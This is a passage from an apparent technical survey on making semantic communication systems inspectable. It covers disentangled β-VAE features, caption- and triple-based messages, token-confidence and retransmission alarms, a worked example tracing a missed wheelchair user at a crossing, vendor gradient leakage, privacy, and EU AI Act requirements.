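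Tools that translate activations into text now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

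## Can the transmitted message be made readable by design?

Every method for translating latent vectors adds another model or test that can go wrong. Engineers could avoid translation by building an encoder whose output people can read. In Zhang's view, the most promising direction for semantic communication is to combine large models with explicit messages, such as tokens, plans or knowledge graphs, so that people can audit what the models generate.

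Some designs send numbers but try to give each number a single meaning. Others send words, outlines, or entries from a catalogue that the sender and receiver share.

### One meaning for each number

Designs that separate features often use a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose training puts a higher price on information in the latent vector. For each picture x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent number, then draws the number at random as z = μ + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, give the training objective, which can be written as a loss:

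loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is small when the decoder can rebuild the picture from z. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this picture, q, departs from a standard Gaussian, p. For a single latent number it equals

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture carries no information and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8 nats, or about 5.5 bits, before multiplying by β. If β is 4, using that number is worthwhile only if it improves the first term by more than 15.2.

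Burgess and colleagues compared networks on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The network with β = 1 spread the position over four latent numbers, and in places a small change to one of them made the dot jump. The network with β = 150 used two numbers, and small changes to either moved the dot slightly.

The same pressure makes the encoder discard content. In a test with white shapes, Burgess and colleagues gave a network the true position, size, shape and rotation, then gradually raised the amount of information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the reconstructions preserved only position. Size was also right by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position came first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place greatly increases the pixel error. An encoder trained this way on street scenes might therefore discard a distant cyclist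 long before the brightness of the sky, even if it represented the two separately.

### Sending only the features a task needs

The 2023 system by Ma and colleagues uses a β-VAE. The encoder describes a picture with 32 numbers, and the sender transmits only those that matter for the task, over an ordinary digital link. The receiver fills in the rest from its own knowledge base and reconstructs the picture. During training, the decoder receives ẑ = gz + n instead of z, where g is the channel's gain and n combines rounding errors with channel noise.

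In one demonstration, the sender transmitted only the skin colour of a light-skinned woman. The receiver's knowledge base held a picture of a darker-skinned woman, and the system redrew that picture with light skin. The redrawn picture showed a different person, even though the skin colour had arrived correctly.

Ma and colleagues also built a prototype from two Raspberry Pi computers connected by Wi-Fi. The table compares it with JPEG.

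| Pictures | Method | Compression | Transmission time | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | JPEG | 1.81 times | 10.88 ms | 17.49 dB |
| Handwritten digits | β-VAE trained with noise | 78.4 times | 0.30 ms | 16.07 dB |
| Faces | JPEG | 4.49 times | 9.53 ms | 30.17 dB |
| Faces | β-VAE trained with noise | 384 times | 0.18 ms | 19.73 dB |

Ma and colleagues describe the PSNR values for faces as close, but they differ by 10.4 decibels, which means about 11 times the squared error. They acknowledge that the example face is a bit blurry but note that it is still recognisably a light-skinned woman with long hair. The two methods also sent very different amounts of data, so the table doesn't show which is better at a given size. In simulation, the β-VAE trained with noise had a higher PSNR than an opaque jointly trained code, which is the fairer comparison.

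None of these results measures whether the features are readable. The evidence for readability is four example faces, one each for skin colour, face orientation, gender and hairstyle. Training does not name the 32 numbers, so somebody has to vary each one, watch how the decoded picture changes and choose a name for that number.

### What unlabelled pictures cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning separate features without labels is impossible in general unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data.

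The proof resembles the earlier argument about rotated codes. If skin colour and hair length are independent numbers with the same Gaussian distribution, rotating the pair gives two mixed numbers that are also independent and have that distribution. Unlabelled faces therefore cannot show which code keeps the two features separate, however many faces there are. The theorem extends this to any set of independent features with a probability density. They can always be remapped in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every old one and the pictures stay the same.

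Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven datasets and 50 random starting points for each setting. The random starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without labels. An operator that retrained a β-VAE would therefore have to recheck what each number meant.

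Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem does not rule out success in practice, because real pictures may have structure that a suitable method can use. The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) adds that existing methods work to some extent because their penalties already act as assumptions about such structure.

Burgess and colleagues suggest how a β-VAE might come to give each feature its own latent number. Features that affect the reconstruction more should be stored more precisely, but the encoder can only set the noise separately for each latent number. If darkness affects far more pixels than a cyclist does, giving each its own number lets the encoder store darkness more precisely. It could not do this with a rotated code, in which each number mixes both features. The argument does not apply to features that affect the reconstruction equally.

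Labels are a more dependable remedy. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) calls for researchers to be explicit about their assumptions or supervision. An operator that needed a "skin colour" number could train it on labelled faces and test whether changing it altered anything else. Labels would also help with features that often occur together, such as gender and hair length. Without labels, one number might encode both, and a sender that selected "gender" would also transmit hair length.

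### Captions and outlines

Words do not need this kind of naming. Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *ES-ISC Demo*, present an image system that sends several things a person can inspect:

- a caption written by an image-to-text model
- a map with a category label, a box and a rough boundary for each object
- a second map with finer outlines from the Segment Anything Model
- small cropped pictures of the objects in the most important region

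At the receiver, CLIP's text encoder converts the caption into a vector, and a generator draws the picture from this vector and the maps. The transmitter and receiver don't have to be trained together. As in LAM-SC, the separate steps also make faults easier to trace.

Ye and colleagues report compression of more than 100 times and high-quality reconstruction, but they give no quality scores and no numerical comparison with an opaque system. Their example caption describes a batter in a white uniform and blue hat, with a catcher in a red uniform and black helmet crouching behind. It has 173 characters, or 1,384 bits at eight bits per character. If the picture were 512 by 512 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, compressing it 100 times would leave about 63,000 bits. The caption would use about 2% of those bits, and the rest would be available for the maps and cropped pictures.

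A caption alone can be much smaller than the picture, but it loses detail. *Text + Sketch* (2023) describes codecs that preserve what people would consider the content at below 0.003 bits per pixel, or fewer than 100 characters for a picture of that size. Because many different pictures fit the same 100 characters, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Image Compression with Text-guided Encoding for both Pixel-level and Perceptual Fidelity*, avoided generating pictures from text and used the caption to guide the encoder instead.

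Researchers disagree about whether longer captions help. *SDGIC* (2025) asks for fewer than 20 words, arguing that too much detail can add noise without closing the gap between text and image. *Extremely low-bitrate Image Compression Semantically Disentangled by LMMs from a Human Perception* (2025) instead adds a description of each important object, because short captions give the generator too little detail. Its sender also removes phrases about objects that are not in the picture. This check is easier with text, because a sender would have to translate an opaque vector before checking it.

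The check catches only some mistakes. *Generating Accurate and Detailed Captions for High-Resolution Images* (2025) distinguishes invented objects from wrong attributes. Searching the picture for each object the caption mentions would expose an invented glove, but could miss a blue hat described as red and would not reveal an object the caption left out.

### Inspecting the baseball picture

Suppose the original image also showed an umpire, and the sender transmits the baseball caption with a labelled map but no cropped pictures. An inspector has a copy of the received message. The table lists some possible faults and the evidence that would reveal them.

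| Fault | Can the inspector find it from the message? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong bit changes "bat" to "cat" | Yes, because the sentence no longer makes sense | A copy of the text before transmission |
| The caption includes a bat but the map does not | Yes, although either could be wrong | The original picture |
| The captioner writes "red hat" for a blue one | No | The original picture |
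| The caption and the map both omit the umpire | No | The original picture |
| The generator draws the catcher in white | No | The rebuilt picture, which contradicts the caption |
| The generator gives the batter a beard | No | The rebuilt picture shows that the beard was an addition, and the original shows whether it was right |
| The captioner omits umpires because its training captions rarely included them | No | Tests of the captioner, or its training data |

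A recipient who sees only the generated picture may miss errors that an inspector could see in the transmitted text. *Semantic Communication based on Generative AI* (2025) gives an example in which noise changes a caption to "There ys a red traffic light". The error is obvious in the text, but the generator still correctly draws the traffic light, so the picture shows no sign of the error. If the noise had damaged the word for the colour, the generator might have filled in a colour, and only someone with the text would know that it was a guess.

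### How much the caption controls

Even a correct caption is useful for inspection only if the generator follows it. In *Source-Anchored Visual Autoregression for Extreme Image Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this with SAVAR, a codec that sends a caption and some opaque image tokens. The tokens represent the picture at several coarse scales, and the generator adds the finer scales. The tests did not involve a radio link.

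In one setting, each picture takes 66 tokens of 12 bits, or 792 bits, and a caption of about 41 characters on average. Wang and colleagues kept the tokens and changed only the caption, then measured LPIPS, a learned score of how different two pictures look:

| Caption | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.427 |
| None | 0.448 |
| Generic | 0.449 |
| From another picture | 0.450 |

Using a caption for the wrong picture made the result only slightly worse. When Wang and colleagues guided the generator with text alone, the LPIPS score rose to 0.716. The opaque tokens therefore controlled most of the picture's appearance, and an inspector who read only the caption would miss the more important part of the message. But LPIPS measures overall appearance, so the wrong caption may have changed details that barely affect the score.

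SAVAR did better than ARPC, an opaque codec that sends only tokens. ARPC scored 0.470 while using a third more bits. SAVAR's caption accounts for about half of the difference in score, since SAVAR scored 0.448 without it. The two codecs also use different tokenizers.

Wang and colleagues use "semantic drift" for pictures that look realistic but alter the original's content. Their examples suggest that combining the caption with the tokens reduces drift, but they advise against using SAVAR for forensic or diagnostic images.

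### Triples rewritten by a language model

For text, a readable message could be a list of facts. *GLASS* (Bacaloni and Sacco, 2026) first extracts triples of subject, relation and object, such as (catcher, wears, helmet). The triples form a small knowledge graph, which the system turns into a short summary. A language model, either T5 or BART, then shortens the summary.

Depending on the mode, GLASS sends either the tokens of the shortened text, which an inspector can turn back into words, or the language model's internal vectors, which are opaque. It does not send the triples themselves. The same language model rebuilds a sentence at the receiver, and BERT replaces words that seem wrong.

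Bacaloni and Sacco simulated both modes with 872 short sentences from a standard sentiment test. The table shows the average percentage similarity between the original and received sentences for the versions with BART.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Graph, tokens | Graph, vectors | No graph, tokens | No graph, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dB | 76.5 | 73.0 | 60.5 | 76.5 |
| 6 dB | 90.0 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 84.0 |
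| 10 dB | 91.0 | 81.8 | 72.5 | 86.2 |

The readable version matches the best opaque one at 2 decibels and beats it at higher signal strengths. It also needs far less bandwidth. Judging by the savings Bacaloni and Sacco report, the tokens took about 230 kB for the whole test, while the vectors took about 36 MB, roughly 150 times as much.

The benefit of the graph itself is less certain. Without it, BART's text was as long as the original, so at 10 decibels, where channel errors are rare, the received sentences should have been nearly perfect. Their similarity was only 72.5%, which suggests that something other than noise damaged them, perhaps the rewriting or BERT's corrections. Part of the graph's apparent advantage may come from this weak baseline. With T5, the graph reduced token traffic by 35%, compared with 18% for BART, but similarity at 10 decibels was only 82.5%.

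Bacaloni and Sacco warn that aggressive compression can remove fine detail. They chose the sentiment test partly because it depends on details such as negation, but they measured text similarity, not whether a positive review stayed positive. As the earlier examples showed, similarity scores can barely change when a sentence's meaning is reversed. If a program reduced "Do not give another 5 mg of morphine" to (nurse, give, morphine), an inspector could read the triple but couldn't tell from it that the negation and the dose were missing.

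### A shared catalogue of patches

In *Explicit Semantic-Base-Empowered Communications for 6G Mobile Networks*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace words with a catalogue of "semantic bases". A network converts small patches from many pictures into vectors, and a clustering program groups similar vectors. The centre of each group becomes a base. As with the codebooks used for image tokens, the sender transmits only the index of the nearest base for each patch. The receiver turns the bases back into patches and joins them.

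The system uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels for the most important 20% of the picture and 32 by 32 for the rest. It also protects the more important half of the picture more strongly against noise. In simulations with equal bandwidth, its LPIPS was on average more than 20% better than that of four other systems, two of them learned and opaque. But BPG, a conventional codec, generally had better PSNR and structural similarity when the signal was strong. Larger patches also lose detail that can matter for a task. With large patches alone, a classifier included the right answer among its top five guesses for 60% of rebuilt pictures. Using small patches for a fifth of the picture raised this to 80%, but took about 60% more bandwidth.

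The explicit bases are only partly readable. *Semantic Communications with Explicit Semantic Base for Image Transmission* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version, shows that the bases can be decoded into small reference images that an inspector could look at. However, nobody has named the bases, and a patch of 32 by 32 pixels may show only part of a wheel. A test picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels would need about 3,300 indices. The 2023 version also sent learned corrections to the reference images, which left part of its message unreadable.

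The catalogue makes one kind of error measurable. The encoder can calculate the distance between each patch's vector and its nearest base, and a large distance means that the catalogue has no good match for that patch. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different type of scene without updating the catalogue, colours and details became distorted. A high average distance triggers a catalogue update, which does not require retraining the network.

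The update rules could also create a bias. A base loses importance while unused, and the system deletes it when its importance falls below a threshold. If wheelchairs appeared only once a week, the system might delete their bases, and the encoder would represent the next wheelchair with the nearest remaining patches, perhaps from a bicycle. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but an engineer could predict it from the published rules and check the deletion records for it.

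### The choice behind the message

A caption or list of indices is an exact record of what the sender transmitted, whereas a heat map only estimates what mattered to a model. But the record doesn't explain why the sender chose that content. A captioner that describes both uniforms but omits the umpire is itself a large model, and explaining the omission would require the same probes, attributions and experiments as for any other encoder. The semantic-base system uses methods such as Grad-CAM to score the importance of each base, so the reasons for giving a region more detail are no clearer than those scores.

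Readable messages make it easier to look for bias. Suppose an operator has 1,000 pictures with a cyclist and 1,000 with a wheelchair user. A word search might find that 950 captions mention the cyclist and only 700 mention the wheelchair user. But the operator would still need labels for the original pictures.

The words could also carry meanings that a human reader would miss. If the sender and receiver trained together on reconstruction alone, they might develop a private code in which "crouched" also made the generator draw a cloudy sky. This is less likely in ES-ISC, which can train its two ends separately, or GLASS, which uses pretrained models without further training for the task. An engineer could test for such a code by paraphrasing captions and checking whether the pictures changed, much as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with explanations of activations.

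The generator's additions are the easiest of the remaining errors to expose, because the receiver already has the information needed to identify them. GLASS could underline the words that BERT replaced. An image system could show the caption beside the picture, so the recipient could see that the caption doesn't mention the batter's beard.

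## How could a fault be caught and traced on a working link?

On a working link, the receiver has no original to compare with the picture it rebuilds, and it may have only milliseconds to decide whether to use that picture. Nobody can interpret the encoder in that time, so some designs instead estimate how badly the channel damaged each part of the message, which doesn't require explaining the model. Engineers can trace the fault later, when they have more time and access to both ends.

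### Treating doubtful tokens as lost

A wrong token can do more harm than a missing one, because a receiver that knows a token is missing can try to fill the gap from context. Liu and Wang (2026), in *TONIC*, built a receiver around this idea. Their system turns each picture into 576 tokens from a codebook of 16,384. For each position i, the receiver uses the received signal r to calculate the probability of every possible token k. Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities:

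cᵢ = maxₖ P(token i = k | r)

Let w be the cost of accepting a wrong token, and λ the cost of erasing the token and letting another model fill the gap. Accepting the token has an expected cost of w(1 − c), so the receiver should accept it only if this is no more than λ, which means

c ≥ 1 − λ/w

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong token and 0.2 for an erasure, the receiver needs to be 80% confident in a token to accept it. In a more important position, where the penalty for a wrong token is 4 and the penalty for an erasure is still 0.2, it needs to be 95% confident.

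In practice, nobody knows λ exactly, so Liu and Wang sorted the positions into a few groups, tried different thresholds for each group on stored pictures, and kept the thresholds that gave an image classifier the lowest loss. A transformer fills the erased positions before the classifier processes the tokens. In simulations with ImageNet photographs, the full system was more accurate at most signal strengths than versions without the gating or without the extra protection for important positions.

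Liu and Wang also measured the share of accepted tokens that were wrong. This figure can be misleading, because a receiver that accepted only 10 of the 576 tokens, all of them correct, would score a perfect 0 even though the transformer had supplied 98% of the picture. A live receiver could not calculate the share, because it doesn't have the original tokens, but it could count its erasures, and a sudden rise would be a useful alarm.

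The receiver also needs to keep a record of where the erasures were, because the completed picture may look normal. Qiao, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *Token Communications*, simulated a similar system that also sent a label for the picture's category over a separate, error-free channel. When 40% of packets contained errors, a score for how well the system preserved the picture's meaning fell by only 4.2%. With the label "Pit Bulls", the receiver could draw a convincing pit bull from a badly damaged transmission, but not necessarily the dog in the original picture.

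### Requesting only the damaged features

A receiver can also request the damaged parts again. *SemHARQ*, the system that weights features by task, does this with pictures of vehicles. The receiver has to recognise a vehicle seen by another camera and identify its colour and type. It uses a small network to score each received feature for distortion, instead of relying on one checksum for a whole block. It then requests the distorted features again, and the sender fills any remaining space with new features, starting with the most important. If three of eight features arrive damaged, the next transmission could carry those three and five new ones.

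At −2 decibels, where the noise is stronger than the signal, the system's best match was the right vehicle 68% of the time, compared with about 58% for a system that only sent new features and 52% for one that only repeated old ones. The distortion network helped most on very poor links. At −6 decibels, it improved accuracy by a relative 68% for recognising vehicles, 13% for vehicle type and 3% for colour, but the system still recognised only about 17% of vehicles.

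The main difficulty is deciding how much distortion should trigger a request to resend. *Semantic HARQ for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that the threshold and the measure of semantic distortion usually lack clear definitions. According to *Joint Source-Channel-Check Coding with HARQ for Reliable Semantic Communications*, a receiver that estimates quality from a damaged signal may also request too many repeats or too few. Still, *Toward Reliable Semantic Communication* (2026) recommends resending badly damaged features because this improves the worst results, which a good average can hide.

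### Why these alarms miss an encoder's misreading

Both alarms estimate how far the received message differs from the encoder's output. TONIC's confidence is the probability that the receiver has identified the transmitted token. SemHARQ's distortion network learns from how much information the decoded features share with the encoder's features. If an encoder represents a street with a cyclist as an empty street and the link works well, TONIC will report high confidence and SemHARQ will report little distortion.

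A more powerful receiver would not solve this problem, because when the encoder represents two scenes identically, no receiver can distinguish them using the transmission alone. The receiver would need other evidence, such as an earlier picture or a second camera.

Some misreadings do produce ambiguous features, such as colour features halfway between red and orange. SemHARQ's second test could react to these, because it requests more data until the total signal-to-noise ratio exceeds θ(1 + U), where U is the entropy of the receiver's predictions and θ is set to 1 decibel. With ten possible colours, U is at most ln 10, or about 2.3, so for colour alone the requirement never exceeds 3.3 decibels. On a stronger link, the receiver accepts its prediction however uncertain it is. Repeating the same ambiguous features would not help, but an operator could record cases of high uncertainty on strong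 links as possible encoder faults.

### Replaceable skills

An alarm seldom shows which component is at fault. Fu, Xiao and Skoglund (2026), in *SkillCom*, argue that this is especially hard to determine when a single language model compresses a text, adapts it to the channel and interprets it. They divide the work into four "skills":

1. Abstraction turns the source text into short units of meaning.
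2. Transmission selects the units to send.
3. Repair compensates for units that did not arrive.
4. Execution produces the answer.

Every unit has the same six fields: its text, type, relevance to the task, importance in the source, robustness to the channel and token count. Engineers can therefore inspect the units between skills and replace one skill without changing the others.

Each unit travels in its own packet, and the receiver discards any packet with a wrong bit. At 7 decibels, the simulated channel gets about one bit in 1,300 wrong. With the highest robustness score, a 100-character text takes 1,600 coded bits, and the receiver would discard it 71% of the time. Five units of 20 characters would take 320 bits each, and the receiver would discard each one only 22% of the time, so about four would usually arrive. Ordinary links correct many bit errors before discarding a packet, so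 this simulation probably exaggerates the benefit of dividing the message.

Fu and colleagues tested SkillCom on 100 questions that require facts from several documents (HotpotQA) and 100 examples from conversations in which the system tracks a customer's requests (MultiWOZ). They scored the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones from 0 to 1. On the questions, the best version scored 0.68 and a single-model system scored 0.51. On the conversations, the best version scored 0.42 and the single-model system scored 0.03, but the best version identified all of a customer's requests correctly in only 8% of cases.

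They then removed or simplified parts of the best version for each task:

| Version | Questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| No channel-aware selection | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| No repair | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| No removal of duplicate units | 0.59 | Not used |
| No language model in abstraction | 0.52 | 0.36 |

On the questions, the version in the last row also did not remove duplicates, so the drop from 0.59 to 0.52 is a better measure of the language model's own contribution to abstraction than the drop from 0.68 that Fu and colleagues emphasise.

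Removing duplicates is also the best example of how these tests can locate a problem. Adding this step, with nothing else changed, raised the score on questions from 0.59 to 0.68 but lowered it on conversations from 0.42 to 0.25, so the step must have caused the drop. However, these scores are averages over 100 examples. Fu and colleagues did not trace an individual wrong answer, or introduce a fault deliberately to see whether they could find it.

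### Tracing one fault

Suppose a roadside camera sends image tokens to a control centre, which reports whether a pedestrian crossing is clear. One evening it reports "clear" while a wheelchair user is crossing, and no alarm goes off. The sender has an encoder and a selector that drops less important tokens. The receiver has a completion model that fills the gaps and a classifier that produces the report.

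The engineers first need a fault they can reproduce. They have a set of test pictures with known content, including one of a wheelchair user on this crossing. They send that picture 20 times, and the report is "clear" every time. Random noise is unlikely to cause the same error 20 times. To rule out the radio link, they connect the sender to the receiver by cable, and the report is still "clear".

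Next, they replace one module at a time:

| Replacement | Report |
|---|---|
| None | Clear |
| A larger encoder that uses the same tokens | Clear |
| A selector that sends every token | Occupied |
| A completion model that leaves gaps empty | Unknown |
| A different classifier | Clear |

Two of the replacements prevent the false report. The original selector dropped the tokens that showed the wheelchair user, and the original completion model filled the gap with empty road, so replacing either module is enough. The engineers could test all 16 combinations of original and replacement modules and use Shapley values to divide responsibility for the error among them, but they already have two possible repairs.

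So far, the engineers have explained only the test picture. But the sender kept the picture from the evening of the fault and a record of the tokens it transmitted. The wheelchair user appears when the engineers decode all of the encoder's tokens, but the crossing is empty when they decode only the transmitted ones and fill the gaps. The selector therefore dropped the person in the real case too.

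To find out whether this is a bias, they run the selector on 400 pictures of people on foot and 400 of wheelchair users:

| Position in the picture | People on foot dropped | Wheelchair users dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 12 of 40 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Elsewhere | 4 of 360 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| All positions | 16 of 400 (4%) | 62 of 400 (15.5%) |

Wheelchair users are nearly four times as likely to disappear, but the selector drops both groups at the same rate when they are in the same place. Wheelchair users appear at the left edge more often because the kerb is lowered there.

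This points to a selector that ranks positions regardless of who is there. TONIC's extra protection works similarly, averaging the importance of each position over many pictures and then using the same map for every new one. If those pictures seldom showed anyone at the lowered kerb, the map could rate that area as unimportant.

The engineers can test this explanation by moving the people in the test pictures. If position is the cause, the report should change to "occupied" when the wheelchair user is in the middle and to "clear" when a person on foot is at the left edge. In that case, recalculating the map with more pictures of people at the kerb should help, but training the encoder on more pictures of wheelchairs would not.

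This fault was fairly easy to explain because the selector followed a simple rule. If replacing the encoder had changed the report instead, the engineers would have located the fault but might have needed probes or attribution to explain it.

### How long the checks take

Many of these checks run a model repeatedly. Qiao and colleagues estimated that turning a picture into tokens and filling in the missing ones takes 19.2 milliseconds on Nvidia's DGX Spark and 34.9 on its Jetson AGX Orin. Transmission, including repeats, takes 43.7 milliseconds at 6 decibels and 26.7 at 9. The processing estimates assume that the hardware reaches its advertised speed, so real times would probably be longer.

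The table applies these estimates to a picture of 256 tokens, the size that Qiao and colleagues used.

| Check | Model runs | Faster chip | Slower chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process the picture once | 1 | 19 ms | 35 ms |
| Test 16 combinations of modules | 16 | 0.31 s | 0.56 s |
| Remove each token in turn | 256 | 4.9 s | 8.9 s |
| Estimate Shapley values from 100 random orders | 25,600 | 8.2 min | 14.9 min |

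Running the models in parallel on the same chip would not shorten these times, because the estimates already assume the chip is fully used. A larger model would take longer.

Even a single run can cancel out the time saved by avoiding a retransmission. Sending a picture once takes about 26 milliseconds, and processing adds 19.2. The total of about 45 is slightly more than the 43.7 milliseconds that transmission with repeats takes at 6 decibels. This comparison slightly favors retransmission, because a receiver that requests repeats also has to decode the tokens. Ma and colleagues report that no general method exists for deciding, while a link is running, whether to resend damaged content, regenerate it or discard it. They add that regenerating a command cannot help once a robot has acted on it.

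Only alarms that need little computation are therefore practical for every message. TONIC's confidence values add little work because decoding the signal already produces them. Operators could run the slower checks on a sample of messages or after a complaint.

When an alarm goes off, the link needs a safer mode to fall back on. In *Rethinking the Foundations of Two-Sided AI Models for 6G*, Oh, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a base station that served both ordinary 5G devices and devices with learned signal processing. A semantic system could similarly keep a conventional mode for resending doubtful pictures, although they did not test switching modes after a fault.

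### Vendors that share no weights

Engineers can swap modules freely only if they have access to both ends of the link. The phone and the base station often come from different companies, which may not want to reveal their models. Oh and colleagues describe 3GPP's three types of training for such a pair. In Type 1, one side trains both models and transfers one of them. In Type 2, the companies keep their own models but exchange latent vectors and gradients. In Type 3, the two sides take turns training their own models, which substantially reduces performance.

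Exchanging gradients can reveal a lot about a model. Suppose the sender's company transmits the same vector z for two training examples with different correct outputs, y₁ and y₂. The receiver's model f produces f(z) both times. If the loss is the squared error, the gradients it returns are

g₁ = 2Jᵀ(f(z) − y₁)  and  g₂ = 2Jᵀ(f(z) − y₂)

Here J is the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how each output changes with each number in z. Subtracting the gradients removes the unknown f(z):

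g₁ − g₂ = 2Jᵀ(y₂ − y₁)

The sender's company knows y₁ and y₂, so it can work out J from enough pairs of examples. In a simulation, Oh and colleagues recovered J almost perfectly and then estimated the other model's output with a relative squared error of about 3.5%.

An engineer would also need J to draw a gradient heat map for the receiver. A company that withholds gradients to protect its model therefore prevents outsiders from using this kind of explanation.

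Oh and colleagues propose that the receiver return only the change in the loss when the companies slightly alter their models. Training this way was about as accurate as exchanging gradients, and the receiver's side sent less than 1/15,000 as much data. Engineers might be able to trace faults in a similar way, with the sender hiding one token at a time and the receiver's company reporting how much the result changed. This would be slow, and Oh and colleagues' experiments used measurements of the radio channel, not pictures or text.

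Companies can build compatible models without sharing their designs. In *Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025), Qualcomm trained two different encoders for channel measurements, and a partner trained a single decoder that worked with both and was only slightly less accurate than separate decoders. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) reports that 3GPP is studying what information companies would need to exchange to do this.

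*Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026) proposes agreeing on a public message format before training models for it. In its experiments, giving parts of the message agreed meanings helped independently trained models communicate, but a shared compact format was not enough to ensure that they could. A public format would also let engineers insert test messages and inspect real ones without revealing the models.

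Retraining either model can break compatibility, so engineers tracing a fault would also need to know which versions were running when it occurred.

### Private content in explanations

The engineers in the crossing example could confirm what happened only because the sender had kept a picture of the person in a wheelchair, but storing such pictures creates a privacy risk. Logs of SkillCom's readable units create a similar risk, because anyone who obtains one can read parts of the message.

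Encryption protects tokens in transit, but Ma and colleagues point out that the devices at either end still have them in readable form. They add that current systems cannot control access according to what the tokens mean. An explanation could also reveal something that the receiver would not otherwise see. For example, if a system sends only the clothing from a picture of a person, a heat map drawn over the original picture would also show the person's face.

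Measuring bias also requires sensitive information, because engineers need to know which pictures show wheelchair users. They can reduce the privacy risk by using staged test pictures of people who have agreed to take part. Alternatively, the sender's device could compare the source with the reconstruction, report only whether they match and delete the original soon afterwards, but deleting the original would prevent engineers from investigating a fault reported a month later.

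### Legal requirements and standards

In the European Union, the most relevant law is the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. Its 2024 text does not mention semantic communication, so how it treats a system depends largely on what the system is for. The high-risk list in Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The crossing camera might therefore count as high-risk, but a codec for holiday photographs would not.

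The 2024 text requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow human oversight. Developers must check their training data for possible biases, and operators must be able to interpret the system's output. None of these rules requires anyone to explain a latent vector. Test pictures, logs and comparisons between groups would probably do more to meet them than a heat map. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it excludes the category that covers road traffic.

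These requirements are not yet in force for high-risk systems. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems on the Annex III list. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents the amendments as a simplification that keeps the law's main provisions, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly bought time.

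According to Mills, the transparency rules in Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026 and require companies to disclose when people are interacting with AI. The 2024 text of the article also requires providers to mark AI-generated images, sound and text as artificial, unless the system does not substantially alter the user's input. It is unclear whether this exception covers a semantic decoder. The exception would be hard to apply to a picture in which the decoder invented nearly all the detail.

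Technical standards offer little guidance so far. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has named the combination of AI and communication as one of the main uses of 6G, but this is a goal rather than a test that encoders must pass. ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, published a non-binding report in 2023 on making AI processing explicable and transparent. The 3GPP work on paired models covers channel measurements and compatibility between companies, not whether an encoder keeps an object such as a cyclist in what it sends.

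Zia and colleagues list the lack of standards and the difficulty of explaining models in real time among the main obstacles to explainable semantic communication. *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* identifies certifying working systems as another open problem.
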